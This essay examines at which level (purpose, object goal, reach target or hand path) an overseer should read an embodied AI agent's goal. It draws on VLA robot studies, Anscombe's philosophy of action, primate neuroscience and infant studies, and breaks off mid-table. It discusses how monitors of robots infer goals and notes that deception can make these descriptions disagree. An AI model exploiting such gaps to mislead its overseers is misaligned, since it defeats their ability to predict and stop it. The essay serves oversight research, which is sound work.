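# At which level of description should oversight read an embodied agent's goal?

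## What does it mean to describe an embodied agent's goal at a level?

An embodied agent is a system that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or an agent moving through a maze. An overseer is a person or program that monitors such an agent and can stop or correct it. To do that well, the overseer needs some idea of the agent's goal, which can usually be described correctly in more than one way. For example, a robot's goal may be to fetch a mug and also to move its hand to a certain point in space. Philosophers and psychologists have long described human action at several levels, from the reason for acting down to the movement of the limbs. The descriptions mostly agree, so it makes little difference which level an observer uses. But error or deception can make them disagree, and an overseer that reads only one level may then be wrong about what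 the robot is doing.

### One reach, four descriptions

A robot arm's hand rests at the middle of a table, with a mug 20 cm to its left and a bottle 20 cm to its right. Someone who wants tea says "take the mug", and the hand moves left and closes on the mug. At least four descriptions of this event are true. The *purpose* is the reason for wanting the object, here to make tea. The *object goal* is the mug, wherever it stands. The *reach target* is the place where the robot sends its hand, 20 cm to the left. Below that is the *hand path*, the curve the hand follows through the air, with its speeds and small corrections.

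If the mug and the bottle swap places and the instruction stays the same, the purpose and the object goal don't change, but the robot needs a new reach target and a new path to do its job. If the objects instead stay in their original places and the instruction becomes "take the bottle", the object goal changes, which changes the reach target too.

| Description | Mug left, bottle right: "take the mug" | Objects swapped: "take the mug" | Original places: "take the bottle" |
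|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | make tea | make tea | perhaps something else |
| Object goal | mug | mug | bottle |
| Reach target | 20 cm left | 20 cm right | 20 cm right |
| Hand path | leftward curve | rightward curve | rightward curve |

The last two columns share a reach target although the robot is after different things. That is because the reach target depends on two things at once:

*reach target = f(object goal, scene)*

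Here *f* finds the object in the scene and returns its position. Anyone who knows the object goal and the scene can work out where the hand should go. Inferring the goal from the movement is riskier. If the hand heads for a spot where a mug stands, the natural guess is that the robot is after the mug, but that guess assumes the robot used *f*. Suppose the mug was 20 cm to the left every time the robot practised. One robot might learn to go for the mug, and another might learn to go 20 cm left on hearing "mug". As long as the mug stayed in that spot, both would make the same movements, so watching them would not reveal which one had learned to go for the mug.

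This is a current problem for vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.5, a much-studied VLA, as a pretrained vision-language network joined to an "action expert" that produces movements in short sequences called chunks.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, trace the problem to the training data. They contrast two idealised policies, or rules for choosing actions. A grounded policy works out which object the instruction refers to, finds it in the scene and acts on the result. A lookup policy matches the instruction to the nearest one from training and runs the kind of movement that went with it. In the demonstrations they study, the instruction alone is almost enough to identify the task,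 and in most of the task sets the layout of the scene is too. Where both policies fit the demonstrations, nothing in training favours the grounded one. More of the same data didn't help much either. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks.

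### Pulling the levels apart

It helps to change either the scene or the instruction while keeping the other fixed. In an *object swap*, the objects exchange places but the instruction stays the same, so the same object goal requires a different reach target. In an *instruction replacement*, the scene stays the same but the instruction names another object in it.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) added both kinds of change to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. They define a task by its instruction, environment and success condition, and divide the environment into backdrop, objects and starting layout. Their position change alters only the starting layout, while their task change alters the target object or the action. The original LIBERO included neither change. Its test tasks repeated the training tasks with very slight shifts in object positions, so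 either of the two policies could score above 90%.

Instruction replacement is a fair test only if the robot could carry out the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues used ten simulated scenes with six objects each, for sixty pairings of scene and target, and another thirty-six pairings on real robots. Within each scene, they kept the layout, the robot's starting pose, the kind of movement required and the destination the same. Every alternative object was visible and within reach, so a robot that went for the wrong object cannot have done so because the right one was hidden or too far away.

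The choice of what to record matters as much, because success rates don't show what the robot did when it failed. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore record where the gripper first closes, and Jiang and colleagues record a committed approach to an object separately from a finished task. Chen and colleagues went further and labelled 381 runs of π0.5 under altered scenes and instructions by comparing each with the original behaviour, the requested behaviour and the other training tasks. The robot did something familiar from its demonstrations in 69% of the runs and moved incoherently in only 4%. Most of the failures would therefore look to an observer like a robot competently doing a task.

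Zhang and colleagues point out that an object swap alone can't separate two explanations. If the hand still goes left after the mug has moved right, the robot may be reaching for a place it remembers for the word "mug", or it may be repeating what it always does at this table. Replacing the instruction can separate these explanations. Suppose the robot learned to fetch bottles at a different table, where the bottle stood straight ahead. Back at the first table, with the mug in its usual place on the left and the bottle in its usual place on the right, someone says "take the bottle". The hand should go right if the robot locates the bottle, left if the table alone determines the movement, and straight ahead if the robot reaches for the place it remembers for the word "bottle". Zhang and colleagues found both errors among six VLAs.

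Holding the scene fixed also helps researchers look inside the network, where *f* may fail. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) relies on the fact that when the scene is fixed, only the words can cause differences in the model's internal activity.

### One action, several true descriptions

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man working the handle of a pump. He moves his arm up and down, pumps water, refills a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisons the people who live there. He may also be clicking out a rhythm with the handle. All of these descriptions are true. On Anscombe's view, the man performs one action, which is intentional under some of the descriptions and not under others.

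Her test for whether someone is doing something on purpose is whether we can ask "Why?" and mean "For what reason?" The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know he was doing it, so if the man has never noticed the clicking, he is not clicking on purpose. Where the question does apply, the answers form a series. He moves his arm to pump, and he pumps to refill the supply. The robot's descriptions form the same kind of series, since it moves its hand 20 cm left to take the mug, and it takes the mug to make tea.

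Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. His arm moves as before and the same people die, but he gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so his answer does not make the poisoning intentional in her sense. An overseer with a perfect record of the arm's movements could not tell this man from a murderer. But Anscombe asks whether a man's word is enough to settle what his intentions are.

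Philosophers have disputed whether there is only one action here. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* sets out an objection from Alvin Goldman: John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but his killing Smith did not, so the two cannot be the same act. The dispute matters little for oversight, because both sides can accept that several descriptions can be true together while only some of them explain the movement.

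The "Why?" test is less reliable to borrow. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, notes that a self-deceived person acts on purpose while being wrong about the reason, and that a dizzy person can know without looking that they are falling, and why, even though they are not falling on purpose. A VLA that outputs only movements cannot answer the question at all.

Another test carries over better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, some philosophers identify a person's real reason by what the person would have done had things been different. Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it not been delicious, but not had it been unhealthy, then health was her reason. An object swap is the same kind of test. The mug is both a mug and the thing on the left, so swapping it with the other object shows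 whether the hand follows the mug or the position.

### Parts, causes and persistence

So far "level" has meant a level of description. Whether anything inside the agent corresponds to these levels is a separate question, and the literature on human action has often conflated the two. Bonini, Ferrari and Fogassi (2013), in *Neurophysiological bases underlying the organization of intentional actions*, describe someone reaching to open a candy box, whose intention could be to grasp the lid, to remove it or to eat a candy. They find it unclear at which level to look for the intention, and whether any unifying concept of intention exists.

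Some of the difficulty is that "goal" has several meanings. Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, distinguish three. A goal may be a more abstract action (one grasps a cup to drink), a desired state of the world (one grasps it to have a clean table) or an object (the cup itself). The mug example mixes all three. Making tea is an action, the mug is an object, and a hand 20 cm to the left is a state of the world.

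This mixture limits how the levels can fit together. In one kind of hierarchy, each level consists of parts of the level above. Getting milk consists of walking to the fridge, opening the door and grasping the carton, and opening the door consists of gripping the handle and pulling. Uithol and colleagues argue that such a hierarchy only describes the behaviour. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could refute it, and since nothing causes its own parts, "getting milk" in this sense cannot explain the walking. Nor can this hierarchy include a mug as a goal above a movement, because a movement is not a part of a mug.

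The other way to build a hierarchy of goals is to have each level cause the one below it. The goal of getting milk causes the agent to stand up, which causes it to stretch its legs. This lets objects and states of the world count as goals, but each level has to exist separately from the ones below it. Someone who inserts "open the fridge" between "get milk" and "pull the handle" is therefore claiming that the controller contains a distinct state for opening the fridge.

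An overseer that hopes to read an object goal inside a robot assumes something like the causal version. A true description of the robot as going for the mug is no evidence that the robot contains a state that represents the mug, let alone one that moves the arm. Researchers have to look for such a state, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a fact from a network's internal activity.

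A hierarchy of causes is easily confused with a hierarchy of parts. *Evidence for a distributed hierarchy of action representation in the brain* (Grafton and Hamilton, 2007) distinguishes kinematics, object-centred goals and outcomes, which roughly match the hand path, the object goal and the purpose. Uithol and colleagues object that Grafton and Hamilton first treat these levels as causes but later rank them by complexity, which belongs to a hierarchy of parts. Uithol and colleagues also doubt that causes alone can put the levels in order. Feedback runs up the levels as well as down, and where somebody gripped an object last time affects where they grip it next, so the causes form a network with no obvious top.

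Uithol and colleagues instead order levels by how long a state persists. They model this on a robot controller by Jun Tani and Yuichi Yamashita, a network of 180 units, each connected to all the others. Some units could change their activity quickly and others only slowly. After training, the fast units ran through the same pattern each time a movement was repeated. The slow units stayed constant through the repetitions and handled the switch from one movement to another. Nobody had programmed a hierarchy into the network, and the slow units did not control the fast ones. The behaviour came from the interaction between them. The demonstration is modest, as Uithol and colleagues acknowledge, because the movements would rank near the bottom of any ordinary hierarchy of action.

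The idea fits the table fairly well. The hand path changes from moment to moment, the reach target lasts until the hand arrives or the mug moves, the object goal remains even if the mug is moved, and the wish for tea outlasts the grasp. Grafton and Hamilton find a similar thought in the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, whose example is someone lighting a cigarette in the wind, who changes the movements but keeps the outcome fixed. But persistence can mislead an overseer, because a robot that relies on a remembered place can hold "20 cm left" just as steadily as another robot holds "the mug", and the difference shows only when something moves.

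### What an overseer needs from a reading

The overseer's most immediate need is to predict the robot's next movement. If a child has put a hand on the left side of the table, describing the goal as "20 cm left" is enough to justify stopping the arm, while "the mug" is enough only if the overseer also knows where the mug is and can rely on the robot to find it there.

An overseer also needs to predict behaviour in a new scene. Tomorrow the mug may be beside a hot pan. If the object goal controls the robot's movement, the overseer can use it to predict whether the hand will go near the pan, but can't use yesterday's reach target. If the robot instead moves to remembered places, the object goal would give the wrong prediction and the old reach target would be the better guide. The overseer therefore has to know which of these controls the robot.

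Finally, the reading has to come in time to intervene. An overseer can know the requested object as soon as the instruction arrives, but the place depends on the scene, and the path becomes visible only as the hand moves. How much time remains depends partly on the controller. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 plans ten actions, carries out five and then plans again from fresh images. Another VLA, SmolVLA, by default carries out fifty actions before it takes in a new image. On an arm that makes ten movements a second, π0.5 therefore takes in new images every half second and SmolVLA every five seconds, which is ample time for a 20 cm reach. An overseer that waits to see which way the hand is going may have little time left to act. One that can inspect the planned actions before the arm starts can already know the reach target, or at least the next stretch of the path.

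## Do brains keep the object goal and the reach target apart?

Brains keep the two apart to some extent. A monkey or a person can settle on a goal before a reach target appears, and neurons in several parts of the brain represent the goal until then. Uithol and colleagues point out that a hierarchy of causes requires this kind of separate state. But most of the goals in these experiments are not objects like the mug, and the brain areas that represent them do not form a neat sequence from abstract to concrete.

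### A goal with nowhere to reach

Someone who wants a mug and sees one learns what to take and where to reach at almost the same moment, so it is hard to say which of the two the resulting brain activity reflects. Nakayama, Yamagata and colleagues (2008), in *Transformation of a virtual action plan into a motor plan*, pulled them apart by letting a monkey know which member of a pair to take before the pair appeared. Hoshi (2013), in *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association*, describes how a trial of this symbolic cue task runs:

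1. The monkey looks steadily at a point on a screen for 1.2 seconds.
2. A coloured shape appears for 0.8 seconds. A green circle or a yellow square means "take the right one", and a red diamond or a blue cross means "take the left one".
3. The shape disappears, and the monkey waits another 1.2 seconds with no targets on the screen.
4. Two grey squares appear side by side in one of six positions. Only now can the monkey work out where to put its hand.
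5. After another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds the squares turn white and the monkey reaches. Touching the correct square earns it some fruit juice.

Two shapes signal each goal, so a neuron that responds alike to the red diamond and the blue cross is not just responding to a picture. The positions of the pairs overlap, so the same spot on the screen can hold the left square in one trial and the right square in another. The monkey may therefore make the same reach for opposite goals, or different reaches for the same goal. In the earlier formula, "the left one" corresponds to the object goal and the position of the pair to the scene.

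Nakayama and colleagues recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which lies in the frontal lobe just in front of the motor cortex. After the coloured shape appeared, neurons there distinguished "left" from "right" but rarely distinguished the shapes themselves. One neuron fired more after either of the shapes that meant "left". Once the grey squares appeared, the activity came to reflect where the correct square was on the screen. Another neuron fired more when that square was on the far right, whichever member of the pair it was. Some neurons carried the goal at first and then a mixture of the goal and the position of the pair. Hoshi suggests that these neurons help turn the goal into an action, which is what *f* does in the mug example.

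Neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex represented the goal early in the trial, but the reach target eventually replaced it. Neurons further forward, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, continued to represent the goal even while the monkey reached. Anyone reading only the premotor neurons late in the trial would therefore find the reach target but not the goal.

A neuron's role also does not stay fixed. In another task that Hoshi reviews, one signal specified which arm to use and another specified which target to touch, in either order. Some premotor neurons encoded the arm, some encoded the target, and others responded only to a particular combination, such as the right arm and the left target. What a neuron responded to after the first signal did not predict what it would respond to after the second, so labelling it "a target neuron" would have been a mistake.

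### How the goal gets there

In *Processing of Visual Signals for Direct Specification of Motor Targets*, Yamagata and colleagues compared the symbolic cue with a cue that showed the monkey where to reach. Dorsal premotor neurons responded to the visible place after about 90 milliseconds and to the goal conveyed by a symbol after about 150. These response times suggest that a visible place reaches the premotor cortex by a shorter route than a goal the monkey has to recall from a symbol. Hoshi thinks the shorter route comes from the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, which connects directly to the dorsal premotor cortex and carries a lot of spatial information. The two response times come from different cues, so they don't mean that the brain settles on a place before a goal.

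The brain seems to have separate states for the goal and the reach, but several areas represent the goal at nearly the same time, and none of them plainly controls the rest. The timing does not fit a goal that starts in the prefrontal cortex and passes down to the premotor cortex. In the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, neurons distinguished the shapes after 130 milliseconds and the goals after 150, which is no earlier than in the dorsal premotor cortex. The upper part, which would have relayed the goal between the two, took 170. The goal also appeared at least as early in the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain, but the globus pallidus specified the reach about 30 milliseconds later than the cortex.

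The progression is smoother within the premotor region. *Rostrocaudal functional gradient among the pre-dorsal premotor cortex, dorsal premotor cortex* (Nakayama, Yamagata and Hoshi, 2016) reports recordings from three neighbouring areas during the same kind of task. The front two areas represented the goal and combined it with the target positions. As the movement approached, the foremost area contributed less and less, while the dorsal premotor cortex and the motor cortex behind it represented the action.

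### Is "the left one" like "the mug"?

The grey squares are identical, so the monkey can tell them apart only by which side they are on. The goal "the left one" is more abstract than a point on the screen, but it is still spatial. Hoshi acknowledges that it is unclear whether the same brain areas support goals that specify an object.

One experiment suggests that the dorsal premotor cortex may not keep the object goal and the reach target apart. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity*, Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) had monkeys judge which of two colours was more common in a checkerboard and then reach for the target of that colour. The targets swapped colours at random between trials, much as the mug and bottle swap places in an object swap. The dorsal premotor cortex showed activity related to the decision only when the monkey knew which reach went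 with which colour. This activity was missing when a monkey had decided on red but did not yet know where the red target would be, much like a robot that has heard "mug" but not yet found one.

The prefrontal cortex is a better candidate for encoding the object goal. The review *Interference between Space and Time Estimations* describes experiments by Genovesio and colleagues in which monkeys compared a red stimulus and a blue one by how long they lasted or how far away they were. Some prefrontal neurons reflected which stimulus the monkey was going to choose. Of these, 92% preferred the same colour in the duration and distance tasks, and also in a simpler matching task that required no comparison. This is fairly close to an object goal, since the preference was tied to the stimulus and stayed the same when the reason for choosing it changed.

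Not every search for a goal signal has succeeded. Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, trained rats to remember a location and reach it from different starting points by different routes. They looked for a memory of the current goal in the rates, order, timing and shared variation of prefrontal firing, and found none. The neurons instead grouped places that were equivalent for the task. A rat navigating a maze is doing a very different task from a monkey choosing a coloured target, but the result is a reason not to assume that a flexible animal must have a readable goal state in the expected place.

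In people, researchers can use goals that sound more like instructions. In *The dorsal premotor cortex encodes the step-by-step planning processes* (2022), Nakayama, Sugawara and colleagues scanned 28 volunteers who saw the word "Open" or "Close" and then a picture of a sliding door. To open a closed door, they had to tilt a joystick toward the side opposite the handle. If the door was already open, they had to do nothing. In other trials, the instruction was simply to tilt right or left. Different but partly overlapping parts of the dorsal premotor cortex became active when the volunteers interpreted the instruction, turned the goal into an action, and prepared to move. Such scans show where the brain is working harder, which is weaker evidence than finding a neuron that distinguishes one goal from another.

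Pilacinski, Wallscheid and Lindner (2018), in *Human posterior parietal and dorsal premotor cortex encode the visual properties*, separated the result from the movement in another way. Volunteers pressed buttons to move an object on a screen, and the experimenters varied how the object moved so that the visible result could change independently of the button press. Early in planning, activity in both the parietal and the premotor cortex reflected the desired visible result. Later, the activity shifted towards reflecting the movement needed to produce that result.

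### What damage to the frontal lobe shows

This evidence shows that goals are *decodable*, meaning that researchers can recover them from recorded brain activity. It doesn't show that the activity is *controlling*, meaning that the animal would act differently if the activity changed. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the brain or study people with brain damage.

Hoshi recounts an experiment in which monkeys bent their wrists when they saw a red signal and straightened them when they saw a green one. The experimenters used a drug to temporarily silence small parts of the premotor cortex. With the dorsal part silenced, the monkeys often made the wrong one of the two movements. With the ventral (lower) part silenced, they made smaller and slower movements. The dorsal premotor cortex therefore helps control which action the monkey selects. But red and green each specified a movement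 directly, without any goal in between, so the experiment can't show that the abstract goal signal helps control the action.

For people, the main evidence comes from *Hierarchical cognitive control deficits following damage to the human frontal lobe* (Badre and colleagues, 2009). The paper gives the example of a person who must decide whether to e-mail or call a friend before choosing the finger movements. If the frontal lobe is organised from front to back, with more abstract decisions further forward, then damage in different places should impair different decisions. The results roughly fit this prediction, as patients with damage further forward had trouble with more abstract tasks. Trouble at one level also made trouble more likely at more abstract levels, but not at more concrete ones.

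This asymmetry suggests a hierarchy, but it could also arise without one. Nee and D'Esposito (2017) raise this possibility in *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* when discussing a similar study of patients. The simplest task in that study was to press a certain button for a certain colour, and the more abstract tasks added further rules. Every abstract task therefore contained a simple one, so a patient who can't match colours to buttons will fail at all of them, whether or not the brain has a hierarchy. But if a patient can still match colours to buttons and fails only when another rule decides which match applies, the abstract decision must need something that the simple one does not.

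In these studies, "more abstract" means only that a decision depends on more conditions. Someone who takes the mug if a guest wants tea and the bottle if the guest wants water is following a more abstract rule than someone who always takes the mug. The evidence therefore bears mostly on the step from purpose to object goal, and only a little on the step from object goal (the mug) to reach target (a place 20 cm to the left).

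The front-to-back picture has changed since 2009. Badre (2024), in *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?*, cites an analysis of 14,371 brain-imaging studies in which position from front to back accounted for around 40% of the variation in which other brain areas were active alongside each part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. This is strong evidence for some kind of ordering, but the top of the hierarchy no longer seems to be at the very front, because an area a little further back, in the middle of the upper lateral prefrontal cortex, appears to influence its neighbours more than they influence it. The number of conditions in a rule doesn't explain the whole ordering, and some researchers still doubt that there is a fixed one.

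### Plans and strokes that ignore place

Two studies from 2026 look for abstract plans more directly. In *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues, 2026), fifty people learned a code in which each coloured shape stood for two characters, each either # or &. They saw two shapes, worked out the four characters while looking at a blank screen for 4.5 to 7.5 seconds, and then entered them with two buttons. Which button stood for which character varied at random and was shown only at the end, so during the wait people knew the sequence but not which finger movements would produce it. Some sequences could be represented by two different pairs of shapes, so that the researchers could distinguish the planned sequence from the shapes people had seen.

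The researchers first trained a classifier on brain activity while people planned sequences with one set of shapes, then tested it on activity while people entered the same sequences after seeing another set. If the classifier succeeded, that would mean planning and execution shared a pattern of activity. Three regions passed a lenient statistical threshold, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner side of the frontal lobe, but none survived correction for the many brain locations tested. A separate analysis of the planning period found that activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more alike for two pairs of shapes with the same sequence than for pairs with different sequences, and this result survived correction. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that the region holds an abstract plan during the wait, but weaker evidence for the link to execution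 described in the paper's title.

Tian, Gupta and colleagues, in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026), recorded from eight frontal areas at once while two monkeys traced shapes on a touchscreen. The monkeys could trace the shapes however they liked, and each monkey developed its own habitual stroke for each shape. They used the same strokes when a shape appeared in a new place or at a new size, and combined them to draw more complicated figures.

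While the monkeys were planning, activity in the ventral premotor cortex depended on the stroke and hardly at all on its location. A classifier trained to recognise the strokes in one location also worked in the others. Activity in the upper lateral prefrontal cortex reflected the location and was affected very little by the stroke. The monkeys' brains therefore represented the type of stroke and its location in different areas at the same time.

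Tian and colleagues also tested whether the premotor activity was more than a response to the picture. They blended pairs of familiar shapes, such as a U and a circle, until the monkeys sometimes drew one and sometimes the other in response to the same image. Activity in the ventral premotor cortex matched the stroke the monkey was about to draw. An overseer would want this kind of evidence, because the neural activity predicts what the animal will do when the input alone cannot. The same activity patterns reappeared when the monkeys used a stroke in a more complicated figure. Tian and colleagues call these reusable units *action symbols*.

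Tian and colleagues' results don't fit a simple hierarchy in which areas closer to the front of the brain encode more abstract information. The prefrontal area, which many theories place near the top, encoded the concrete location, while the area close to the motor cortex encoded the kind of stroke, which is more abstract. They suggest that this is because success in their task depended on skilled movements, whereas most studies of abstract thought in monkeys use simple movements to report a choice. However, a kind of stroke is not an object goal, and in the mug example it is closer to "grasp" than to "mug".

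### Reading intended actions from implants

In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) tried to read intentions directly from the brains of two paralysed people. The participants had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, which lies behind the motor cortex near the top of the brain. They intended to lift, slide or rotate something with the left or right hand, in one of two directions. The researchers then used a classifier to try to identify which of the three actions the participant intended. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

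| Participant | Parietal cortex | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| One set of motor electrodes | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| Two sets of motor electrodes | 95.8% | 77.9% and 83.2% |

The parietal cortex also became active earlier. Its typical response began 100 to 300 milliseconds before the signal to go, while the motor cortex typically responded 400 to 600 milliseconds after it. But the motor cortex gave the better reading in a later task, in which the second participant followed an instruction while an irrelevant video played. The researchers could read the instructed action from the motor cortex with 97.5% and 99.4% accuracy, compared with 91.9% from the parietal cortex. The difference in timing therefore doesn't show that the parietal cortex holds the goal and the motor cortex only the movement. Which area gives the better reading seems to depend on the task and on exactly where the electrodes are.

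The classifier recovered the type of action. Bougou and colleagues did not try to distinguish a mug from a bottle, and they could recover the direction of the movement only poorly from any of the implants. Their results therefore identify neither the object goal nor the reach target in the earlier example. They do show that the type of an intended action can be quite easy to decode from the brain even when its direction is hard to decode.

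Designers of neural prostheses have also had to choose which level to read. Hochberg and colleagues (2012), in *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm*, decoded the intended velocity of the hand from the motor cortex, so that the person steered the arm along its path. Musallam and colleagues (2004), in *Cognitive control signals for neural prosthetics*, decoded the place where a monkey intended to reach and moved a cursor there without waiting for the monkey to move. Decoding the endpoint takes less effort from the user, but the machine then has to find a safe path. Because the endpoint is a place, it doesn't identify the object the user wants. If someone moves the cup a user is reaching for, the machine needs a new reading or a way to detect where the cup is.

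### The interface problem

If a brain contains both an intention to take the mug and a plan to move the hand 20 cm to the left, something has to make the two agree. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) call this the interface problem in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*.

An intention specifies an outcome, such as taking the mug. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the motor representations guiding the hand also specify outcomes, such as grasping an object, and not just joint angles and muscle forces. The two outcomes match if one would normally cause or amount to the other. Grasping the object 20 cm to the left amounts to taking the mug as long as the mug is there. If the mug moves and the motor representation doesn't change, the outcomes no longer match.

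Intentions and motor representations agree far too often for it to be luck, but their agreement is hard to explain because they seem to have different formats. Butterfill and Sinigaglia compare two ways of giving a traveller the route to a station, as a line on a map or as written instructions. Both can specify the same route, but you can't turn one into the other just by copying. An intention is like the written instructions in that a person can reason with it. Someone who intends to take the mug and believes it is dirty can conclude that they should wash it. The motor representation can't serve as a step in that reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why it agrees with the intention.

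An earlier model by Pacherie helps to locate the gap. In *The phenomenology of action* (2008) she distinguishes three levels of intention:

- A *distal* intention is a plan that someone can form well in advance and reason about, such as making tea this afternoon.
- A *proximal* intention ties the plan to the present situation: take that mug, now.
- A *motor* intention specifies the movement in detail and guides it as it unfolds, largely outside awareness.

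All three kinds of intention can operate at once, each over its own timescale, but they match the descriptions of the robot only roughly. The purpose corresponds to the distal intention, and the hand path to the motor intention. The object goal and the reach target are harder to separate, because "that mug" already picks the mug out by where the person sees it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia worry about a gap at a lower level, where a thought about that mug has to produce a movement that suits it.

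Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that some intentions refer to an action by pointing to a motor representation. Such an intention is something like "do *that*", where the motor representation determines what "that" refers to. The two can't conflict, because the intention gets its content from the motor representation.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2017), in *Intentions and Motor Representations: the Interface Challenge*, reply that this assumes what it was meant to explain. An intention can only point to a motor representation that already exists, and the puzzle was how the right one came to exist. They propose instead that people store general patterns for familiar kinds of action, called *motor schemas*. A schema for grasping leaves blanks for the object's position, size and orientation. Through practice, a person's concept of grasping becomes linked to this schema, so that forming the intention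 activates it, and perception then fills in the blanks. This causal chain preserves the content of the intention all the way to the hand's movement.

This is a plausible account of how *f* might work in a person, and it also suggests how *f* might fail. If memory supplies the position instead of perception, the person will make a good grasping movement in the wrong place, like a robot that relies on a remembered position.

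Badre describes a related proposal, made with Vaidya, that the brain stores the same knowledge about a task in two formats. One resembles a map of how things relate, for example that adding a coagulant to boiling soy milk and strawberry purée will form strawberry tofu. It is useful for planning because it lets a person work out new possibilities. The other is a set of rules for acting, such as "if soy milk and strawberry purée are boiling, add the coagulant", and is quicker to use. Badre adds that the idea still needs experiments designed to separate planning from execution. Even if the idea is right, it would explain how a plan becomes a decision to act but not how the brain then selects the right movement, because both formats concern what to do.

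The premotor neurons that mix the goal with the position of the squares are a more promising place to look for the interface, but they don't solve the philosophers' problem. "The left one" may already have a spatial format, in which case these neurons only combine one piece of spatial information with another. The experiment would come closer if a monkey learned "the red one" before it saw where the red square was, but Wang and colleagues found no sign of the decision in the dorsal premotor cortex when the monkey knew only the color.

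Burnston (2017), in *Interface problems in the explanation of action*, rejects the other proposals' shared assumption that the content of an intention passes down a single hierarchy, step by step, until it fixes a particular movement. On his view, an intention influences motor processing by making some actions more likely than others, but it doesn't give the motor system a content to fill out, so no translator between the two formats is needed.

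Some of the evidence supports him. Hoshi describes an experiment in which monkeys saw a red and a blue target and learned only afterwards which colour to choose. Premotor neurons first represented both possible reaches, and then only the chosen one. In this case the places came before the goal, and the goal selected among movements that the brain had already begun to prepare. People also sometimes correct their reach towards a target that has moved, even when they do not intend to follow it. But the symbolic cue task shows that the brain can hold a goal before it has a place to reach for. This is harder to explain if intentions only bias the choice between available movements, because no movement towards the goal is available yet.

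The dispute affects how much an observer could infer from an intention. If Mylopoulos and Pacherie are right, an observer who knows that a person intends to take a particular mug, and where the person sees it, can normally work out where the hand will go. If Burnston is right, the observer can tell only which movements the intention favours, and would also have to examine the motor system to find out which one is being selected.

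## Which level do people read when they watch someone act?

Someone watching an action has to infer the goal from the movement. A single reach usually fits several goals, so the watcher has to favour some over others. In most experiments, people who see a hand take something respond more to which object it takes than to the route it follows, and so do babies only a few months old. But this depends partly on assuming that hands go for objects, and the movement alone is much weaker evidence of the purpose.

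### The bear and the ball

In 1998, the developmental psychologist Amanda Woodward used an object swap to find out what infants notice about a reach. As Kiraly (2003) describes it, infants of 6 and 9 months watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two toys, a bear on one side of a stage or a ball on the other. The hand took the same toy each time until the infants looked for less and less time. A screen then hid the stage while the toys changed places. Next, the hand took either the old toy from its new place or the other toy from the old place.

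Infants of both ages looked longer when the hand took the other toy, repeating the movement they had grown tired of, than when it made a new movement towards the old toy. They seem to have cared more about which toy the hand took than about where it went, since the repeated movement should have bored an infant who had followed only the hand's path. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, which suggests that they were responding to a person's action and not just to contact with a toy.

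Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, found the same preference with much simpler scenes. 11-month-olds watched a simple shape, with no eyes or limbs, move around a grid to one of two objects. After eight trips to the same object, the objects changed places, and the infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object. The result barely reached statistical significance, both with 24 infants and in a repeat with 48.

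Looking time is a crude measure, and some psychologists suspect that infants simply stare at whatever looks new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and people, with 1,899 infants. The infants looked about two seconds longer at events that should have surprised them, a small but reliable effect. One statistical check suggested that some studies with weak or negative results were missing, while another found no sign of this. Infants also looked longer, by a similar amount, when something had changed only visually, but the two effects depended on different things. For example, infants who had lost more interest during the first part of a study reacted more strongly to a visual change, but not to a surprising event. So visual novelty probably doesn't explain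 the whole effect of surprising events.

### When both readings fit

Until the toys change places, "the toy" and "the spot" both fit every reach the infants in Woodward's experiment have seen, so those reaches alone can't explain why the infants favor the toy as the goal. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) looked for the origin of this preference in 3-month-olds, who can't yet reach for objects themselves (*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*).

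The researchers varied what the infants saw before the test. One group of 20 saw an actor reach for one toy in one place, as in Woodward's experiment. A second group of 24 saw the actor reach for the same toy in two places. A third group of 24 saw the actor reach to one place for two different toys. The researchers then moved the toys and timed how long the infants looked at each kind of reach.

| What the infants had seen | Looking time, reach for a different object | Looking time, reach to a different place |
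|---|---|---|
| One toy, one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| One toy, two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Two toys, one place | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |

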